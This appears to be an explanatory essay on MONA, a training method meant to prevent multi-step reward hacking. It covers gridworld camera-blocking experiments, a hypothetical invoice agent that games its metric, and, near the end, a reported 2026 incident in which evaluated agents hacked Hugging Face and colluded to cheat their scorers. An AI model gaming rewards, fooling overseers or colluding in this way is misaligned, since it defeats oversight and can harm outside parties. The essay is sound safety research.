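After one update, a position's value is the best reward available in one move, and after *M* updates it is the best total reward available in *M* moves. An agent that chooses its moves by this calculation has an optimization horizon of *M*. With *M* = 1 it is fully myopic, and with *M* = 50 it behaves as ordinary RL would with perfect optimization.

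In the example above, an agent with no approval signal would behave as follows.

| Horizon | Best honest total within the horizon | Best hacking total within the horizon | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No box yet | No box yet | Wanders, since every move costs the same |
| 5 to 12 | 0.95 | At most 0.93 | Pushes in one box |
| 13 or more | 0.95 | 1.87 | Blocks the camera |

The boundary at 13 isn't quite firm. An honest agent could instead push B down first and then along the bottom row, which also takes 5 moves. If an agent with a horizon of 12 happened to start that way, the rest of the hack would take only 12 moves, and the agent would switch to it. This is a small example of the accidental set-up that prevents a strict guarantee for MONA.

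A discount factor is a less reliable way to make an agent short-sighted, because it reduces distant rewards without removing them. With γ = 0.9, the honest plan in the example is worth 0.62 and the hack 0.74, so the agent would still hack. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose a fixed cut-off, which gives nearby rewards their normal weight and ignores everything beyond the horizon. If *n* is the first step beyond the horizon, the agent at step *i* maximizes

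> E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ *r*ᴵ(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)]

where the sum runs from *j* = *i* to *n* − 1. The agent gets credit for the real rewards within the horizon, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after it. A short horizon gives something close to MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode gives ordinary RL.

In this formula, approval counts only once. If it counted at every step, an agent with a long horizon could collect more approval by staying in promising positions, much as models padded their solutions to collect more step grades. According to the description of the gridworld code, approval is added to the reward before the *M* updates, but the description doesn't specify how often it counts.

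The cut-off is also less strict for a trained policy than it looks. With a two-step horizon, training the first action accounts for the reward at the second step, but the policy chooses its second action partly for the reward at the third. The third reward therefore affects the first action indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues say these indirect effects are hard to predict, though they expect them to be more benign than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

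Lengthening the horizon has much the same effect as making each step bigger. If 13 moves counted as a single step, the whole camera hack would fit inside it, and even a fully myopic agent would have an incentive to carry it out.

### Exact, noisy and missing approval

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy for the ideal reward. This policy always pushes in exactly one box. They used its expected return from each position as the approval. To simulate a worse overseer, they added random noise with a mean of zero to the approval.

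In the example, exact approval separates the two plans by only 0.02. Pushing B down is a good start to an honest plan, so it gets the same approval as pushing A left. The difference appears at the next move. If the agent walks round B towards the bottom row, it can finish honestly in another 3 moves, and the move scores −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96. If it turns back for A, an honest finish is 5 moves away, and the move scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. (This assumes that the agent's own body doesn't block the camera.) With exact approval, this small difference is enough, because a myopic agent gets no credit for the second box.

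With exact approval, the fully myopic agent didn't hack, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In general, as the horizon grew, behaviour went from failing the task to pushing in one box and then to hacking. Noisy approval moved the first of these changes to a longer horizon, so the agent had to look further ahead to perform well. The changes were gradual because the researchers tested many starting positions, some closer to the hole than others.

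The example suggests why noise did so much damage at short horizons. In some runs the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times the difference of 0.02. If the noise is independent for each position, a myopic agent choosing between those two moves would do hardly better than chance. A longer horizon includes the real reward of 1 for a box, which is about as large as the noise.

Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon that gave strong performance and no hacking. But they could check each horizon against the ideal reward, which a developer facing an unknown hack couldn't do.

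Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. So such approval can be worse for safety than none, probably because random bonuses sometimes reward the moves that set up the hack.

The noise is a fairly optimistic model of human error, because it is as likely to count against the hack as for it. A real overseer might consistently overrate one kind of move. If the overseer in the example overrated turning back for A by more than 0.02, a myopic agent would turn back too, and averaging over starting positions would not correct the error.

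### How wide the safe range is

In the example, horizons from 5 to 12 are safe because the honest plan takes 5 moves and the hack takes 13. A larger grid makes both plans longer. When the researchers tried different grid sizes, both changes in behaviour happened at longer horizons, but the pattern stayed the same.

They then made only the hack longer. This version had four semi-translucent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it started to hack only at longer horizons.

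A long horizon is therefore safe only if every worthwhile hack is longer than the horizon. Anyone can work out the shortest hack in a 4 × 4 grid, but nobody knows its length for a software agent. Farquhar and colleagues say developers would have to make a conservative estimate. A horizon based on that estimate could easily be too short for useful work, because some hacks need fewer steps than the honest task. In the coding experiment, the hack needed as many steps as honest work.

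### Unlearning the hack

Value iteration calculates the best policy for a given horizon, whereas language models learn from what they try. The researchers therefore also trained small neural networks on the puzzle with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and used exact approval for MONA. They ran each method ten times. MONA learned to push in one box, and ordinary RL learned to block the camera.

In another test, a network that always hacked was trained with MONA. It stopped hacking and learned the intended plan in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. Three runs gave similar results.

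In the loan experiment, the MONA agents wrote neutral summaries partly because the model already tended to. In this test, the agent started with the worst possible habit, so MONA's incentives must have changed its behaviour. But exact approval always scored the intended plan higher here, whereas the neutral and hidden rewrites tied in the loan task.

### An approval model learned from examples

The MONA paper's gridworld code is public, so this is the easiest of its three experiments for outsiders to build on. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the exact approval with approval from a trained model, as a developer would have to do for most real tasks.

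Heath, an independent researcher, took the first two rows of the table below from the results Google DeepMind had released for the PPO experiment and didn't repeat the full training runs. The last row is the best of his own runs with learned approval.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
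| MONA, best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The contrast between the first two rows reflects a difference in reward as well as horizon. As Heath describes it, the ordinary RL agent optimized the environment's reward, while the MONA agent also had approval derived from a policy that already stopped at one box. The value-iteration results are better evidence about the horizon because they come from varying it while keeping the quality of approval fixed.

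For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval for a move was the first estimate minus the second, and it replaced the environment's reward. For example, a move with estimates of 60% and 10% would get an approval of 0.5.

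None of the learned-approval runs showed strong hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task. The best agent had an average ideal return of −0.363. An agent that wandered until time ran out in every episode would get −0.50, and one that did this in 88% of episodes and quickly pushed in a box in the other 12% would average about −0.33. So the best agent probably spent most episodes wandering.

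An agent that can rarely get one box into the hole will hardly ever complete the longer task of blocking the camera and getting two in. Its hacking rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety, as Heath points out. A better test would compare it with an ordinary RL agent after equally short training. If the ordinary RL agent didn't hack either, the zero would not be evidence that MONA prevents hacking. Heath's main comparison instead uses ordinary RL after full-length training.

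These were short pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task properly, or one that hacks. Heath discloses that language-model tools wrote parts of the code and ran some of the experiments, and he recommends that someone repeat the runs independently.

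Another limitation is that somebody has to label examples of hacking to train the classifier that recognises hacks, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't identify. A closer test would train the approval model only on people's judgements of whether a move looks useful, without telling them which episodes were hacks.

### Poor approval and poor demonstrations

Noisy approval limits a myopic agent much as poor demonstrations limit an imitator. If the overseer can't tell a useful move from a useless one, the agent doesn't learn to solve the task, just as an agent trained to imitate someone who wanders around the grid will also wander.

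With exact approval, MONA had no advantage over imitation in this puzzle, because the approval came from a policy that played perfectly. A good clone of that policy would also have pushed in one box every time. MONA can do better only when the overseer is better at judging moves than the available demonstrators are at making them, and this experiment didn't test that case.

If the overseer is weak, developers can give a MONA agent a longer horizon, so that it learns more from real rewards and depends less on the overseer's forecasts. They can't do this with pure imitation, which uses no rewards and so has no horizon to lengthen. However, lengthening MONA's horizon restores the incentive for any hack short enough to fit inside it. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could do the task without hacking over a range of horizons, but the width of that range depended on the puzzle rather than on MONA.

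### Language-model agents over more than two steps

No published experiment appears to have tested MONA on language-model agents over more than two steps. Farquhar and colleagues used the gridworld because they couldn't practically run longer episodes with language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a method for dealing with deception by agents, but describes only the original method.

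The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, in which Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted older gridworld safety tests to text and gave them to language models in episodes of up to 50 steps. Like Camera Dropbox, several of the tests have an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

In one test, a boat is supposed to go round a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile. Telling a model the goal helped but didn't solve the problem. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, while a reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction.

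Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by RL on the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, and finer credit assignment didn't solve the problem. Their explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy early, and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

That is a different failure from blocking the camera, which earns reward only after long preparation. Shortening the horizon might not help an agent that has settled for the nearest reward, and could make its behavior worse. Approval might help, since an overseer watching the boat would presumably mark down a step backwards, but Çağatan and Zhao didn't test non-myopic approval. Their text gridworlds would be convenient for trying it, because they have many steps and a hidden reward to check against, and the models are small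 enough for outside researchers to train.

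## Combining the three methods in one training process

Imitation learning, process supervision and MONA leave different problems unsolved, so a developer might hope to combine them so that one solves problems another leaves. The table compares them on five ways an agent can go wrong, assuming that grades and approval don't depend on observed results.

| What could go wrong | Imitation | Summed step grades | Myopic step grades | MONA |
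|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the judge of the present step | Removed: nobody scores the step | Left: a fooled grader gives more reward | Left: a fooled grader gives more reward | Left: a persuaded overseer gives more reward |
| Preparing later rewards | Removed: there are no rewards | Left: later grades count towards earlier steps | Removed: only the step's own grade counts | Removed: only the step's own reward counts |
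| Tampering with the source of feedback | Removed: changing the feedback earns nothing | Left: tampering once can raise every later grade | Reduced: tampering pays only if it raises the present grade | Reduced: tampering pays only if it raises the present approval |
| Copying a demonstrator's faults | Left: exact copying is the aim | Reduced: graders can mark faults down, but a fault that pays later may spread | Reduced: graders can mark down the faults they notice | Reduced: overseers can mark down the faults they notice, including pointless steps |
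| Pursuing goals learned elsewhere | Left: a model can copy actions for its own reasons | Left: a model can earn grades for its own reasons | Left: a model can earn grades for its own reasons | Left: a model can earn approval for its own reasons |

The problems in the last two rows come from earlier training. A later reward can discourage the resulting behaviour if the overseer notices it, but can also make it worse, as RL did with the copied cheating in *Countdown-Code*.

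A developer who combines the three methods can't assume that the combination removes every incentive that any one of them removes. For example, imitation learning removes the incentive to fool a judge only while the agent is being trained to imitate. If the developer then trains the same agent on a judge's grades, the incentive returns.

### A training process for a computer-using agent

Nobody appears to have tested all three methods together on an agent that uses a computer, but researchers have tested or recommended most of the parts.

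Suppose a company wants an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the original order, enters it in an accounts program and schedules the payment. The company measures the share of invoices that the agent closes within a week. The agent could raise this figure by making the program tolerate larger mismatches between invoice and order, because wrong invoices would then close automatically. This is a multi-step hack, since changing the setting doesn't close any invoices by itself.

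The company first trains the agent to copy experienced clerks, so that it starts with sensible actions. Lindner told Filan that when the MONA project began, language-model agents in complex tasks didn't try reasonable strategies often enough for RL to improve them. The clerks' records will include some bad shortcuts, so someone should review the recorded steps. If the company kept only the records in which an invoice closed quickly, later results would again influence what the agent learns.

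After that, the company trains each step only on its own reward, so changing the tolerance gets no credit for the invoices that close later. An accountant who didn't see the trick would probably still wonder why the agent was changing the program's settings.

The reward for a step combines a correctness grade with a forecast of usefulness. The method of combining them matters, as these invented scores show. The weighted sum is the forecast plus a quarter of the correctness grade.

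| Step | Correctness | Forecast | Weighted sum | Forecast, if the step is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same invoice again | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Compare the invoice with its order | 1 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Enter the invoice with a guessed order number | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours guessing, because the overseer expects a guess to get the invoice closed. Counting a positive forecast only when the step is correct avoids this. Negative forecasts should still count when the step is wrong, so that a disastrous mistake scores worse than a harmless one. Liu and colleagues describe a similar rule for code, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a process reward only when the final outcome is correct. For the invoice agent, the condition has to be that the step is correct, because the agent might hack the final outcome.

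The agent can still fool the overseer within a step, for example by writing that it has checked an amount when it hasn't. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. The company can give its overseer help, such as a second model that looks for errors in the agent's claims, or a pair of models that argue for and against the step. Researchers call this *scalable* or *amplified oversight*. According to Farquhar and colleagues, scalable oversight widens the range of strategies that people can understand, and MONA gives the agent no incentive to use strategies outside that range. They recommend using both, but warn that all existing proposals for scalable oversight work only up to a point.

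Finally, the company uses outcomes only for evaluation. Accountants could audit a sample of closed invoices and count the wrong payments, without using the count as a reward. If the company trained twenty agents and kept the one that closed the most invoices, it would be selecting for outcomes again, though much less strongly than RL does.

A commenter on the MONA announcement doubted that such a design would work, because the agent might learn actions that look good to its judges but don't get the task done. Shah replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu", but would then see the menu and approve of going back, then of clicking on "Book". He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes. His answer works for careless mistakes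 that the overseer soon notices, but an overseer who always thinks a wider tolerance is harmless would keep approving it.

### How long a step should be

The commenter imagined steps of about ten tokens (words or parts of words), enough for one click, with two models debating each step in front of a third. At 10,000 tokens per debate, the judging would take a thousand times as much text as the acting. Shah recommended much larger steps, of perhaps 100 such actions each. If the debates stayed the same length, the judging would then take ten times as much text as the acting. He also thought that an agent this weak wouldn't need a debate, because an ordinary human or language-model overseer would be enough.

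The agent sees the screen change after every click, so by the MONA paper's definition, a block of 100 actions counts as 100 steps that share one reward. The invoice agent could change the tolerance and close several invoices within one block. An overseer who judged the block by the number of closed invoices would reward the hack even though the update was myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest starting with a natural unit as the step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. The step should be no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan they can't recover from. For example, developers might stop a research agent after an hour and ask whether its approach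 is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

He expects developers to find the limit partly by thinking through what a model could do in a given time, and partly by testing how well their oversight works over different periods. Filan pointed out that better oversight should allow longer steps, but that some kinds of corruption, such as sycophancy, don't take long.

Steps can vary in length. For the invoice agent, a hundred actions of data entry might be safe, while a single click can release an irreversible payment. The company could end the step before any such click and have the overseer judge the proposed payment first. Farquhar and colleagues warn that steps might have to be very short for strongly superhuman agents, and they don't know how short a safe step would be.

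Shah also recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly errors, such as approving of a click on "Save" that had produced an error message. This is an exception to MONA's rule that overseers shouldn't observe consequences, but it fits Theorem 3.1. The agent already has an incentive to control the state that its action produces, and showing the overseer that state doesn't give the agent an incentive to control later ones.

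Shah's two recommendations conflict somewhat. The immediate result of a single click is one changed screen. The immediate result of 100 actions might be a page of closed invoices, which is close to the outcome the company wanted to keep out of the reward. Developers have to choose more carefully what the overseer sees at the end of a step as steps get longer.

### Tests on agents that use tools

*Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test of such a design. Its method, SWiRL, trained Google's open model Gemma 2 to answer questions using a search engine or a calculator. For the search task, the model first made 50,000 attempts at 10,000 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. SWiRL then trained the model to choose a better action from each point it had reached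 in those attempts. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored the quality of each new action in that context.

Nobody carried out the new actions, so their results couldn't affect the scores. The positions came from fixed records, so an action couldn't earn credit by leading to a better position. The training was therefore myopic and scored actions by a judge's opinion instead of their outcomes, much like MONA.

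Accuracy on the search task rose from 58.6% to 67.8%. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions outside the training data, it rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. So myopic training on a model's judgements can improve a tool-using agent, at least on short tasks with a limit of five searches. The study didn't test for reward hacking, and answering factual questions gives an agent little opportunity for it.

Goldie and colleagues also compared ways of filtering the attempts. SWiRL did best with attempts in which a judge considered every step reasonable, whether or not the final answer was right. Ordinary fine-tuning performed well only on attempts filtered for right answers, probably because it copies the recorded actions, while SWiRL uses them only as starting points for the model's own next steps. A developer who wants to keep outcomes out of training may therefore find it easier to use myopic RL than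 to have a model imitate its own attempts.

Many other recent methods base step rewards partly on outcomes. *StepTool* (2024) rewards each tool call for being valid and for contributing to the task, which resembles the two-part reward for the invoice agent. But it measures the contribution by comparing the action with the final one, so it judges each step in hindsight. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a version of StepTool as a baseline and combines its step rewards with a reward for the whole task. Liu and colleagues' survey includes ITPO, which derives a reward for each turn of a conversation from the final result, and HISR, which uses hindsight to identify the important sub-goals. Methods like these could credit the tolerance change for the invoices that closed later.

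*MENTOR* (2025) combines imitation with RL in another way. A stronger model demonstrates how to use tools, and the student earns rewards for following the demonstrator's general approach, without having to copy every action. The student has more freedom than under strict imitation, but it also has a score it could try to inflate.

### Combinations that restore an incentive

Training the grader on outcomes can undo the benefit of a myopic update. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that labels each step of a solution and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction, but the step labels can still become more accurate because checking the steps helps the grader predict the result.

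For the invoice agent, such a grader could learn that a wide tolerance predicts success. A myopic update would then reinforce widening the tolerance, much as roll-out approval reinforced slanted rewrites in the loan experiment.

Even if every approval is a forecast, adding approvals up across steps restores a different incentive, to influence the overseer's later forecasts. Suppose the invoice agent can start by checking an invoice, for an approval of 0.7, or by writing a reassuring template for its progress reports, for 0.6. The template makes each of the next three steps look more thorough and raises the approval for each from 0.6 to 0.8. Under MONA, checking the invoice scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. If the company adds up the approvals for all four steps, writing the template scores higher, by 3.0 to 2.5.

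Developers also commonly penalize the agent for drifting away from the policy it started with, which they may have trained by imitation. Training then maximizes

> expected return − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Under this rule, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each action by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the action's return, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

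In the customer-survey example, the analyst chose the manipulated sample 5% of the time, and ordinary RL gave it a return of 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the random sample. An agent that starts by imitating the analyst chooses the manipulated sample 28% of the time after training with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and 74% of the time with β = 0.05. The penalty limits the hack but still leaves it more common than before training. Combining the same penalty with MONA's approvals, 0.5 for the manipulated sample and 0.6 for the random one, reduces the share from 5% to about 2% with β = 0.1.

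Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance isn't directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. Suppose clerks widened the tolerance in 30% of the situations where they could, and phoned the supplier to confirm its bank details in only 1%. An agent that always widened the tolerance would incur a penalty of 1.2β each time, and one that always phoned would incur 4.6β. The penalty would discourage the careful habit almost four times as strongly as the bad one. It's also hard to choose β when nobody can detect the hack.

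Çağatan and Zhao used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 in their gridworld training. Their 7-billion-parameter model still learned to step on and off one tile in the boat race and finished with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They used the same weight in all their runs, so the results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

*Quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits optimization more directly by aiming for a fairly good return, such as Filan's example of the 90th percentile, instead of the highest one. Farquhar and colleagues think the right percentile would be hard to choose. Lindner didn't think either quantilization or MONA was clearly better and wanted someone to compare them in practice. He also suggested combining them, by optimizing a less trusted reward cautiously and getting foresight from an overseer's approval.

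### Foresight or hindsight

Even with assistance, an overseer who sees only a pleasing answer and must forecast its effects may never find out that it was wrong. To reduce sycophancy, Liang and colleagues proposed *hindsight feedback* in 2025, in which overseers see a simulation of the consequences of an AI system's action before they rate it. For example, an assistant might tell a shopper that a cheap laptop can edit videos because the shopper wants to hear it. An overseer who saw only the conversation might be satisfied, but one who also saw the simulated shopper struggling with the laptop would not.

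Farquhar and colleagues take the opposite view. They accept that sycophancy needs a remedy, but argue that hindsight lets an agent profit from multi-step hacks, as in their loan experiment with roll-outs. For future superhuman systems, they think it will be safer to use forecasts and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

Which approach is better probably depends on what the simulation shows. Hindsight seems most useful when the overseer sees the outcome people care about, such as whether the laptop can edit videos, which the assistant can't change by flattering the shopper. It seems most dangerous when the agent can improve the displayed result without improving anything else. For the invoice agent, the simulation would show many closed invoices, which is what the hack produces.

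Many agents will have opportunities both to flatter their overseer and to corrupt a later measurement, and the loan experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback would do less harm in that case. A useful experiment would give the same agent both opportunities and train one version of it with each kind of feedback.

### What MONA costs and when to pay it

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less observed reward than one trained with ordinary RL, and it will probably miss discoveries like AlphaGo's Move 37. Lindner told Filan that he hopes MONA agents can become good enough to do things like automate alignment research, with much less risk, and that he isn't aiming to match the best that outcome training could achieve.

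Collecting approval also costs money. A myopic update needs less computation because it doesn't pass rewards back to earlier steps, but Lindner agreed that collecting the approval probably costs more than this saves. However, MONA agents learned more efficiently in some experiments, because they found good first steps easily and then explored from better positions. Lindner thought it plausible that MONA would even improve current systems' performance.

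The MONA paper nevertheless advised developers in 2025 not to use the method on the systems of the time. It argued that those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to make the method worthwhile, and it recommended more monitoring first. Shah gave a similar reason in the comments on the announcement, writing that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet, "let alone multi step reward hacking".

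Until MONA becomes necessary, developers can patch the reward whenever they notice a hack. According to Farquhar and colleagues, patching works only if someone can notice the bad behaviour, correct it without breaking the agent, and replace the running system before serious damage occurs. They expect these conditions to fail as agents become more capable, particularly if models can copy themselves.

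They made an exception for safety properties where a developer can't accept even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. For current training, they concluded that developers who include a monitor's score in the reward shouldn't optimize over the whole episode unless they are willing to tolerate encoded reasoning.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes the view that serious reward hacking is rare look weaker. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to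 cheat evaluations*). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of a wider effort in which agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat.

The agents spent days on multi-step reward hacking and harmed an outside company in the process, so the argument that the stakes are too low to justify MONA no longer holds for agents like these.

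It's less clear that MONA would have prevented the attack. We know what the agents were trying to do, but not which part of their training taught them to do it. If ordinary RL had rewarded them for long preparations that ended in a high score, MONA would have removed that reward. If they acquired an interest in scorers some other way, they could have kept it under MONA. MONA's special advantage is with hacks that nobody recognises, and the investigators could recognise this one once they read the agents' messages. The incident is therefore at least as strong an argument for better monitoring as it is for MONA.

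The incident makes a realistic test of MONA more urgent. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that such a test was the main thing the project had hoped for but not achieved. He said it should have become much easier since, because language-model agents and the methods for training them had improved. He suggested that researchers first try to build the best possible agent for a real task, then compare different ways of providing the approval.
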